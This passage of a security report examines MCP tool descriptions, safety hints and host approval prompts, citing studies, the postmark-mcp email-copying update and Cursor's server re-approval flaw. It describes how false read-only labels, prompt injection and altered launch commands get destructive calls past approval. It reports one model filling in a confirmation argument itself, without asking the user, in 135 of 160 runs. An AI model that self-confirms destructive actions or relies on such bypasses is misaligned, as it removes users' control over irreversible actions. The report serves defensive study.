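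### A missing confirmation and an upload

One of the real tools in the Fudan study submits orders to a trading exchange called MAX. According to the tool's description, "a confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution". The code contains no such prompt and sends orders straight to the exchange.

Even if the tool's destructive hint is correct, the false promise of a confirmation step can weaken other checks. A model that reads the description could reasonably call the tool early, expecting the user to review the order before anything happens. A user who has read it could reasonably choose "always allow", expecting the tool to ask anyway. If the host prompts for each call, the user may click through its prompt, believing that a more serious one will follow.

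Shi and colleagues classify the case as overclaimed functionality combined with state mutation. The tool's author may have meant the host's own approval prompt, but would then have been guessing, since only some hosts show one.

The other case is a tool described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR". (OCR turns images of text into text, and Markdown is a simple text format.) The code uploads the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read the description to mean that the conversion happens locally, but it could mean only that the PDF starts out on the user's machine, which would make the description accurate.

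Either way, the user doesn't learn that the document leaves the computer. A per-call prompt would show the path of the file, say a confidential contract, and the user would approve what looks like a change of format. The conversion would succeed, leaving the user with a Markdown file and no reason to look further. The user can't undo the upload as they could an unwanted edit, because the outside service already has a copy.

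### Carelessness, malice and the person approving

Most of the mismatches look like carelessness, though Shi and colleagues did not measure intent and avoid accusing individual developers. The most common fault is a description that promises more than the code delivers, as happens when a developer describes a planned feature and never finishes it. Such a description might attract more calls to a malicious tool, but it doesn't conceal anything harmful.

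Other mistakes make a tool useless for its stated purpose. One tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. An attacker would gain nothing from that, so most likely someone pasted in the wrong text. The 2,170 tools with no description also look like mistakes. The Python software kit can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, so an author who writes no comment may publish a tool without a description and never notice.

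Mismatches on the same server also tend to resemble each other. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues attribute this to shared templates and habits. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly half of these servers have just two inconsistent tools, and for them the share can't fall below 50%.

Some of the mismatches could still be malicious. A competent attacker would make a hidden upload look like an oversight, and reading the code can't show why somebody wrote it. The team didn't design either test set around code written to evade the detector, so the detector's recall on deliberately deceptive tools is unknown.

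The person approving a tool call can't see the tool author's motive and would suffer the same loss whatever it was. The PDF converter shows the same description and sends out the same contract whether its author wanted to collect documents or just found an online OCR service easier to use. A mistake can also help an unrelated attacker. If a prompt injection steers an agent towards the trading tool, the attacker benefits from the missing confirmation, although the tool's author intended no harm.

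Motive matters more to the people who run registries or repair tools, because a careless author will probably correct a description when someone points out the error and a malicious one won't. Malicious authors also put false statements where the deception benefits them, while careless errors appear more or less anywhere. The 2.8% of tools with undeclared side effects therefore measures how unreliable descriptions are, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a user is to encounter an attack.

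### Whether the hints match the code

The Fudan audit does not measure how often hints are false. DCIChecker would pass a `delete_note` tool with a false read-only hint if the tool's name, schema and description all matched the code. Conversely, the PDF converter could have a misleading description and an accurate open-world hint.

Some of the software needed to check hints against code already exists. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that searches code for risky capabilities, such as writing files, and can also run a server in a sandbox and record what it does. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while the sandbox runs detected all nine. The scanner does not compare its findings with the hints, though a read-only label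 on a tool that writes files would be an obvious mismatch to look for.

No study has yet checked all four hints against code. The closest approximation is a by-product of work by Yao and colleagues. They had language models read the code of a sample of tools from the official registry and identified 269 destructive ones. They then considered a rule under which every host asks for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. After weighting the sample to represent the registry, they found that 5.4% of destructive tools would still run without approval, because they carried one of those labels and the server itself did not ask for confirmation. The rule would work the same way in every host, so the figure amounts to a share of tools.

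The true share is probably higher than 5.4%. A rule-based program picked the candidates, partly by looking for a destructive label or words such as "delete" in the name, so it was most likely to find tools with honest names and labels. Adding destructive tools that the program missed raised the share to at least 10.6%. Yao and colleagues also assumed that servers were honest, so they didn't look for tools built to deceive.

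Some of these labels may be defensible, however. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but the protocol uses the word only for changes that do more than add things, so a developer who labels an email tool non-destructive could be following the specification. Two people rechecked 60 of the tools, and their judgments about destructiveness differed from the models' in five cases. In all five, the models had classified an action as destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

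A host needs a slightly different number, the share of reassuring labels that are false, which can be estimated crudely. In 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full, about 21% of tools were destructive. If 10.6% of those have a reassuring label, then about 2.2% of all tools are destructive but have a reassuring label. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, leaving out the dominant publisher, at least 34% of tools had a read-only or non-destructive label. Dividing 2.2% by 34% suggests that about 6% of reassuring labels are false. This is close to the 5% row of the earlier invented example, in which 40 writes a month ran without anyone being asked.

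That estimate combines two different populations, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It also omits every tool that is falsely labeled read-only and writes data without destroying any.

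## Pairing destructive tools with 41 host applications to see who asks the user

A false label can suppress an approval prompt only if the host would otherwise have shown one. To measure how often hosts require approval, Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 41 hosts and read the server and host code to determine whether a person must approve each call under default settings. Among pairs involving the 25 hosts that are finished applications, 60.7% let the destructive call run without approval.

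In this study, a tool counts as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

### Five tiers of confirmation on the server

Either side can ask the user before `delete_note` removes anything. The host can show a prompt before it forwards the call, and the server can send a question through elicitation once the call arrives. Yao and colleagues sorted tools into five tiers by what the server does by default:

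| Tier | What happens when a call to `delete_note` reaches the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The server deletes the note. The tool has no destructive label. | 70% |
| T1 | The server deletes the note. The tool has a destructive label. | 20% |
| T2 | The server deletes the note if the call contains a confirmation argument, which the model can fill in itself. | 8.9% |
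| T3 | The server asks the user through the host, but deletes the note anyway if the host can't show the question. | 0.2% |
| T4 | The server asks the user and refuses unless the user agrees. | 0.5% |

The study's main estimate is that 90% of destructive tools fall into the first two tiers, meaning they have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). A destructive label doesn't count as confirmation because it has no effect unless the host reacts to it.

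The confirmation argument in T2 doesn't ensure that the user confirms the action, because the model can set it itself. In 135 of 160 test runs with such an argument, one model set it on its first attempt at the requested deletion, without asking the user.

T3 and T4 differ only when the host can't relay the question, and the protocol has no rule for that case. One database server in the registry asks the user before its tool drops a whole database, but drops it without asking if the host doesn't support elicitation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", although many clients don't.

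Host vendors give server authors the opposite advice. OpenAI tells them that hints do not replace confirmation in the server. Microsoft tells them not to continue with an action if the user does not answer. VS Code cancels a server's questions whenever the user has switched on Autopilot, its mode for unattended work, so a T3 server that treats a cancelled question as permission would delete the note with nobody watching.

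### Where the 269 tools came from

The official registry lists 29,242 repositories on GitHub. Yao and colleagues kept the 17,554 public, unarchived originals in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They sampled 1,000 of these, taking the 200 with the most stars and drawing 800 at random from the rest. In the estimates, each randomly drawn repository represents about 22 in the registry, and each of the top 200 represents only itself.

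A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and code. The team set aside 100 flagged tools that it had used to develop the program and selected 366 of the others. Two language models from different companies then read each tool's code, and a third settled their disagreements. This process identified 269 tools as destructive. Two people rechecked 60 of the tools and chose the same tier as the models for 58.

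The flagging program is the weak point because it caught only 54 of the 319 destructive tools that the models found in 40 repositories where they listed every tool. The 90% estimate corrects for these misses, but the correction is based on only those 40 repositories, so the split between the first two tiers is very uncertain (the interval for T0 runs from 43% to 88%). The two tiers' combined share is more stable and stayed between 87% and 91% whichever single repository the team left out.

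So few servers ask the user that the team could read every one in the sample. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. In 19 of them, 168 tools use it by default before a destructive action. If the host can't show the question, 30 of those tools go ahead anyway, 100 accept a confirmation argument from the model instead, and 38 block the action.

### What the 41 hosts do by default

The hosts are open-source projects, mostly the ones with the most stars in their category. They include 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents. For each host, an AI coding agent traced an ordinary MCP tool call through the source code, assuming a fresh installation. A second agent from another vendor repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same outcome for all of them.

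VS Code, Zed, Gemini CLI, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI ask the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, uses the hints to decide whether to ask. Qwen Code has a language model judge each call. The other 32 hosts have no approval step by default. They include all the SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, among them Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n.

Some of those 32 check a few things. LobeHub, for instance, asks the user about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files, but it doesn't ask before an ordinary call to `delete_note` on a server the user has added. Twelve of the SDKs offer an approval option or a general hook where a developer could add one, so their makers have evidently left the decision to whoever builds the application.

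The team also ran seven hosts against its notes server. Opencode and four SDKs deleted "old draft" without asking the user. Crush and Codex CLI showed a dialog first, and cancelling it kept the call from reaching the server.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found something similar in a much larger group of applications. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, they examined 1,723 GitHub projects and found a blocking approval step in 37.2%. They checked whether the code contains such a step, which is an easier test to pass than having it on by default. Logging is far more common, at 90.8%, but users can learn from a log that the note is gone only after it has been deleted.

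In 39 of the 41 hosts, labeling a tool as destructive did not change whether the host asked the user. These hosts either asked with or without the label, or did not ask in either case. An honest author who adds the label to `delete_note` therefore changes nothing for their users.

### Hosts that act on hints

Codex CLI has the most elaborate rule. According to Yao and colleagues, it asks the user unless the tool is labelled read-only and not destructive, or is labelled both non-destructive and closed-world (meaning it reaches no outside systems). VS Code asks by default, except for tools labelled read-only and servers that run in a sandbox.

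Current documentation partly confirms both readings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. It doesn't mention the exemption for closed-world tools. For VS Code, Microsoft confirms the rule only for the older agent system, which it will remove in February 2027. In the newer system, approval depends on the session's permission level, the organisation's policy and earlier approvals. Microsoft says hints describe behaviour and are "not permission grants".

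Codex also has an optional mode called "writes", added in July 2026. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, it runs tools labelled read-only at once and asks the user before every call to any other tool, with no way to save the approval. Vaughan also says that the ordinary "auto" mode runs unlabelled tools without asking. This contradicts Yao and colleagues, whose evidence is better because they traced the source code of one specific version, though the two accounts may concern different versions.

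Among closed products, OpenAI's ChatGPT has a stated rule in its developer mode, which asks about every tool not labelled read-only. The same `delete_note` would fare as follows under the four rules:

| Labels on `delete_note` | Codex CLI, default | Codex CLI, "writes" | VS Code, older system | ChatGPT developer mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Destructive | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
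| Non-destructive | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Non-destructive and closed-world | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Read-only and non-destructive | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

When a label is missing, all four assume the tool could be destructive, as the protocol's defaults suggest. All four also let the tool delete the note without asking the user if its author has falsely labelled it read-only. Under Codex's default rule, two other false labels are also enough to avoid the prompt, even though neither claims that the tool only reads.

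A host that asks the user by default may not ask in every type of session. In VS Code, an agent can work in a separate copy of the project called a worktree, and Microsoft notes that these sessions always run with "Allow all", the permission level at which no tool call needs confirmation.

### Combining servers and hosts

Suppose `delete_note` is a T3 tool, one that asks the user but goes ahead if it can't ask. Zed shows its own prompt first, so the user can decide. Goose has no prompt of its own but relays questions from servers, so the user is still asked. Cline does neither, so the server deletes the note without asking. A T4 version of the tool would refuse to run in Cline.

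Yao and colleagues applied this reasoning to every combination of the 269 tools with the 41 hosts, weighting the tools to represent the registry and counting every host equally. For the 25 applications, the results were:

- The host prompts in 31.9% of pairs.
- The server asks the user in 2.9%, mostly through elicitation.
- The server refuses in 0.4%.
- Qwen Code's language model decides in 3.9%.
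- Nobody asks in 60.7%.

Counting the SDKs as well, the last figure rises to 74.9%, and to 77.3% once the destructive tools that the program missed are included.

The result depends mostly on the host applications. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and servers lower this figure by just over three points. A different list of applications would therefore give a different result. When the team added seven closed products based on their documentation, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share for applications fell to 47.5%, as expected if none of the seven lets destructive calls through unchecked by default.

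The 60.7% is therefore a poor guide to how many destructive calls happen without approval. It gives a little-used chat program the same weight as VS Code and doesn't account for how often people call each tool. It is also based on default settings, although users can tighten them or choose "always allow". It does show that the choice of host matters far more than the choice of server, since a user who moves from Cline to Zed gets prompts for nearly every tool, and no realistic change of servers would do the same.

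### What different defaults would change

The study then recalculated the pairs under three changes. The table gives the figures for the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
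| Every host asks unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user helps little because so few servers ask any. If every server refused to act without an answer, no unapproved call would go through, but most pairs of tool and host would stop working. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the host would ask, the user would agree, and the server would still refuse because it can't see that agreement. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when no one had been asked.

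Asking the user unless a tool is labelled safe is by far the most effective policy. The only destructive tools that still run without the user being asked are the 5.4% with a reassuring label and no confirmation step of their own (at least 10.6% for all hosts when the missed tools are included). Skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, as ChatGPT's developer mode does, would also catch tools wrongly labelled non-destructive, but would prompt users more often.

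In the last column, "harmless" tools are the 97 in the sample that the program had flagged but the models judged not destructive. Most have names or descriptions that suggest some kind of change. The group includes few plainly named read-only tools such as `list_notes`, so 82.6% isn't the share of all harmless calls that would prompt the user.

The rise from 32.5% to 82.6% also doesn't match any actual user's experience, because 32.5% is an average over hosts that ask about nearly everything and hosts that ask about nothing. Someone who uses Cline would go from almost no prompts to prompts for about four in five of these tools. Someone who uses Gemini CLI, which asks every time, would see fewer prompts and lose some protection, since the share of destructive tools running unapproved would rise from zero to 5.4%. The rule is a large improvement as a general default, but a host that already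 asks every time would become less safe by adopting it, unless its users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Adding dishonest servers

Yao and colleagues assumed honest servers, so their 5.4% covers mistaken or debatable labels but not deliberately false ones. Deliberate mislabelling is also possible, as acknowledged in the Model Context Protocol, and a host that follows the rule would never ask the user about a tool falsely labelled read-only.

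The following calculation is this report's own illustration and not a result of the study. Let m be the share of destructive tools that come from lying servers, and suppose that all of these carry a false read-only label and never ask the user themselves. If the honest tools behave as in the study, the share that runs unapproved is

U(m) = 0.054(1 − m) + m

For m = 1%, this gives 0.0535 + 0.01, or about 6.3%. Lying servers would then account for roughly one in six of the destructive tools that don't trigger the prompt, and honest servers with reassuring labels would account for the rest. The two groups would be equal at an m of about 5%. With the 10.6% estimate instead, an m of 1% gives about 11.5%.

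Lying adds little to carelessness in this calculation, but m would probably not stay fixed. An attacker currently gains very little from a false read-only label, because most hosts don't ask about anything and most of the others ask regardless of the label. Of the 25 applications, only VS Code and Codex CLI have a fixed rule that the label can switch off. If every host adopted that rule, the same false label would work on all of them, which would give more people a reason to use it.

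A host that always asks leaves nothing unapproved, whatever the value of m. How much that is worth depends on what happens at the prompt. Take 1,000 destructive calls that the user does not want, ten of them to lying servers, with the rest spread across tools in the study's proportions. Assume that the lying servers also use innocent names and descriptions, so that the user can't recognise their calls as harmful even at a prompt:

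| Share of recognisable unwanted calls that the user refuses when asked | Calls that run if the host always asks | Calls that run if the host asks unless the tool is labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 109 | 157 |
| 50% | 505 | 532 |
| 13.6% | 865 | 873 |

For an attentive user, always asking prevents nearly a third of the harm that the label rule lets through. In the bottom row, which uses a measured value, the two hosts are almost equally bad. The label rule shows the user 94.6% of the honest destructive tools, so the user would catch as many unwanted calls as with constant asking if fewer prompts made them about 6% better at spotting those calls (from 13.6% to 14.4%, for example).

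### How much attention a prompt gets

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they took to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

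The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were as low at the start as at the end.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at OpenAI that reviews requests in the user's place. In a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have interrupted a person, and the reviewer approved 713 of those. A high approval rate is expected when only about one request in a hundred deserves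 a refusal, but the rarity of such requests is also a reason people stop looking.

People who tire of the prompts often turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of its users' interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python", which can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that, in 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. Prompting users about four in five harmless-but-suspicious tools could lead more of them to choose "always allow", and the 5.4% figure would then no longer apply to them.

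Hosts should also be wary of treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and conclude in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead. A host that responds to repeated approvals by offering a standing approval may be offering it to a user who has stopped reading the requests.

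Reducing the number of prompts doesn't reliably restore users' attention, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

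The group with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran did so because a person approved them at the prompt. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment can't show that fewer prompts made people careless, but it is evidence against assuming that a host will get better answers by asking less often.

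Yan's results also show that people can do much better than 13.6%. The reported figures imply that the group asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in ordinary language, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study had to recognise a dangerous command among dozens. A prompt for an MCP tool could resemble either, depending on how clearly the tool's author wrote the name and arguments and how many prompts came before it.

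Some experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they turn on automatic approval in Claude Code more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching can catch a model that has misunderstood its task, because the user can see the mistake. But if a server deletes notes while reporting a harmless result, the user sees no reason to interrupt.

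Vendors are increasingly using a model instead of the user to review tool calls. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans have by default sent each tool call to a classifier, which blocks actions it rates as dangerous. Claude Code now often doesn't ask the user unless the classifier blocks an action. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers mostly let through.

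The 89% probably doesn't carry over to tools with false definitions. A reader can usually tell what a shell command will do from its text, but a call to `tidy_notes` shows only the name its author chose. Yan built a classifier that reads each MCP tool's name, description and input schema, and warns that a hostile server could use a misleading name or description to hide a tool's real capability from it. Such a classifier replaces a person who may tire after 50 prompts, but it relies on the same unverified text.

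## The postmark-mcp package, which changed its behaviour and kept its description

In September 2025, a developer added one line of code to postmark-mcp, a server that lets agents send email. From then on, every email an agent sent through the server also went to an address belonging to the developer, but the tool's name and description stayed the same. Koi, the security company that reported the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

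Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. It had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub, but had not published it on npm. On 15 September, according to the security news site The Hacker News, an unrelated developer uploaded a copy to npm under the same name. Digitpatrox's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users’ emails* describes it as a perfect replica in code and description. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer.

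Koi says its software caught the copying "the moment" version 1.0.16 introduced it. Its public report came eight days later, on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but soon deleted the package from npm. On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed every version from 1.0.16 on as malicious. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept leaking emails until their users removed them.

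Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and its own email service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs for suspicious activity and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Postmark believes a malicious actor built trust over fifteen versions and then exploited it. Koi wonders whether an honest developer ran into money trouble or received a tempting offer. The dates fit Postmark's account better, because two days is little time for an honest developer to turn dishonest. The developer gave neither Koi nor reporters any explanation.

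### The dates and the download counts

Some reports give the package a much longer history than it had. Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and imagines a user finding out that an assistant has been copying emails to an outsider "for months". BeyondMachines states as fact that the package had fifteen clean versions "over several months". If The Hacker News has the upload date right, the package was clean for about two days. The copying began on 17 September at the earliest, so no user's emails had been copied for more than eight days when Koi published its report.

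Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total. These figures can both be right, because the package was on npm for only about ten days and most of the downloads could have fallen within a single week.

Digitpatrox attributes around 1,500 downloads to the malicious version alone, which would leave only about 140, fewer than one in ten, for all the clean versions together. On these figures, most people who installed postmark-mcp would never have had a clean version, and for them the copying was a misdeclared effect from the start. The incident was a rug pull only for users who started with a clean version. However, the 1,500 may be the whole package's weekly download count, misattributed to the malicious version, in which case the split is unknown.

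The published estimates of harm come from Koi, which sells a product that blocks packages like this one. Koi calls the numbers a guess. It assumed that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, that each of those was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day, or 24,000 to 120,000 over eight days. Infosecurity Magazine applies the 20% to "15,000 users", which would make 3,000 organisations, but it still reports 300.

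The weakest step in Koi's estimate is treating a download as an organisation, because mirrors and security scanners download packages automatically and one person's computer may fetch the same package several times. With 30 active organisations instead of 300, the estimate falls to between 300 and 1,500 emails a day. Neither Koi nor Postmark reported how many emails were actually stolen, so the true number could lie well outside Koi's range.

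### What users had approved

Suppose a user installed postmark-mcp on 16 September and asked an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The host showed the recipient, the subject and the text, and the user chose "always allow".

On 18 September the host restarts the server and gets the latest version, which *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes as a common way to run servers. The host requests the tool definitions and receives the same ones as before, so the saved approval still applies. The next invoice reaches the customer, and the server reports success. The model has no way to notice the copy either. The server added the extra recipient after the call had left the host. The agents received no instruction to copy the messages, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says the new line of code "told agents using it" to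 do so.

The tool's hints could also stay the same, because the update changed who received the data and none of the hints covers that. Accurate hints would have marked the tool as not read-only, not safe to repeat and open to the outside world, all of which was still true of version 1.0.16. Even the proposed `egressHint` would have had the same value before and after the update, because an email tool is meant to send data out.

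The update left the description unchanged but made the code inconsistent with it. Under the Fudan team's definitions, this is a description-code inconsistency of the subtype they call data leakage. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this pattern "implementation backdooring" and lists it as one of five examples of a rug pull. The others are a swapped description, a redirected server address, a compromised dependency and a gradual drift in behaviour. Of the five, only the swapped description is certain to show up in the tool definition.

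### Which checks could have noticed

Asking the user before every call would not have helped. Koi complains that no assistant asked whether it should copy the email to a stranger, but the host couldn't have asked that because the extra recipient wasn't visible to it. A careful user who checked every invoice would have seen the right address each time and approved the call.

A host that compared the new definitions with the approved ones would have found no difference, because according to Koi the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16.

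Pinning the package version would have kept the user who installed it on 16 September on a clean release. But anyone who installed the package a few days later and pinned the current version would have pinned the malicious one. The security firm Bishop Fox therefore recommends reviewing a package before adopting it and again before moving to a newer version.

A fixed version number also covers less code than many users probably assume. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a server that the network security company Corelight had set to one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the outside packages its code relies on), and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. The malicious line in postmark-mcp was in the package itself, but another attacker could put one in a dependency.

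Corelight then froze five servers completely. It installed each one once, from a list with a fingerprint for every dependency, and launched the installed copy directly. The package lists stayed the same through 457 starts over two weeks. But frozen code also misses fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the usual launcher would have fetched, and some of those packages were important for security.

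Reading the code change was the check most likely to succeed, and Koi's software did something close to it automatically. Anyone comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous one would have seen a single added line containing an unfamiliar email address. They would have had to examine the npm package, because Postmark's own code on GitHub was clean throughout. But the developer released sixteen versions in about three days, and few people who install an email tool would read even one. A backdoor spread across a large update would also be much harder to spot.

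OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, recommends restricting what servers can reach on the network and watching for calls to unknown domains. These measures would probably not have stopped this leak, because the server has to contact Postmark to send any email. The blind copy is an extra field in that same message, and Postmark delivers the copy itself, so a firewall around the server would detect only traffic to the usual destination.

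A limit on recipients would have worked better than a limit on domains. If a company had allowed its agent to email only its own staff, for example, its mail system could have rejected the copy. The extra recipient should also have appeared in the email logs that Postmark told users to check. Unlike the success message, those logs don't come from the server's code, but they show a copy only after it has been sent.

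### Malicious updates since then

The best documented later case involves Postman, a company that makes software for building and testing APIs and is unrelated to Postmark. On the evening of 23 November 2025, Pacific time, an automated build at Postman installed outside packages infected with Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program. The project lacked a proper lockfile, which would have fixed its dependencies to exact versions. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, the program found a token that let it publish Postman's packages, and within fifteen minutes it released three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Chehab's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (2025) lists Postman's official MCP server among them. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) reports that the infected versions steal passwords and keys and may destroy the user's home folder, effects unrelated to what the server's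 tools declare. Postman says the packages were available for about six hours, although its own timeline has the last of them online for almost eleven. A user who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided them, and Postman itself planned to adopt a minimum age for updates. A one-day wait would not have been enough with postmark-mcp, whose malicious version stayed up for about a week.

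Other cases are poorly documented, and in several of them an MCP server is only one of many hijacked packages. In June 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account at Mastra, a framework for building agents, and published malicious versions of more than 140 packages. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack with high confidence to a group it calls Sapphire Sleet. The security company Aikido's list of affected packages includes the MCP server for Mastra's documentation. OSV's *MAL-2026-4068* records two malicious versions of another MCP server, from the AntV project. These lists identify the malicious versions, but not how many people ran them or what those people had approved.

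The closest parallel to postmark-mcp is a plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw. It was one of two packages of MemOS, a memory framework for AI agents, that attackers compromised in September 2026 (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). The plugin's malicious code ran when the agent started up or recalled a memory, and received the text of the user's prompt, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). Because the plugin's job is to recall memories, a user who watched it work would have had little reason to suspect it. As with postmark-mcp, attackers have also added malicious code later to skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that they cloned existing skills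 and later added code to steal credentials.

Other attackers publish servers that are malicious from the start. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) covers servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and installed malware before the agent's first tool call. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) points out that approval prompts for tools don't stop this malware, because it runs before any tool is called. A malicious update to any server on the user's machine could do the same, since the server's code normally runs with all of the user's permissions. The developer of postmark-mcp therefore had access to far more than email, but the only malicious code Koi found was the line that copied messages.

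## Cursor's approval of a server by name, and its repair

The postmark-mcp update changed code that no host displays. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had a simpler flaw until July 2025. It stored the user's approval under the server's name, so when the server's launch command changed in a plain text file on the user's disk, Cursor didn't prompt the user to approve the change.

Hosts like Cursor read a configuration file that lists the servers to start. Each entry for a local server has a name, a command that starts the server and, optionally, arguments for that command. Suppose a team keeps such a file in its shared project folder, with an entry called "notes" that starts the notes server. When a team member first opens the project, Cursor asks whether to allow the entry. The member recognises the notes server and agrees.

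In version 1.2.4 and earlier, that answer also covered any command that later appeared under the name "notes". MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) is the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-54136. Anyone who had write access to the shared project, or who could already write files on the user's machine, could have changed the command. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes the same account from Cursor's advisory. The record rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs considerable access to begin with, and higher because the victim doesn't have to do anything.

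Reviewing each tool call would not have helped the team member, because the command runs as soon as the host starts the server.

### What version 1.3 changed

Three researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), so users had no sign that the update mattered for security. On 4 August, the day before the researchers published their findings, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw.

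When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, brought the prompt back. The user must now approve or reject the edited entry before it takes effect. This check is crude, but it means Cursor needs no rules for which edits matter. Unfortunately, a colleague who only tidies the file also triggers a prompt.

The repair covers the text of the entry but not the software that its command downloads. Many entries use a launcher to download and run a package. In VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the sample entry for a browser-control server specifies "@latest" instead of a fixed version. If a postmark-mcp user had an entry like that, its text would have stayed the same when the package became malicious, so Cursor 1.3 would not have prompted the user for approval again.

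Cursor also keeps a separate list of tools that the user has permanently allowed. A reply in *MCP Allowlist not working*, a thread on Cursor's forum, indicates that each item consists of the server's name and the tool's name. If Cursor stores only these names, a permanent approval for `list_notes` would still apply after any change to that tool's description, labels or code.

### What an approval can attach to

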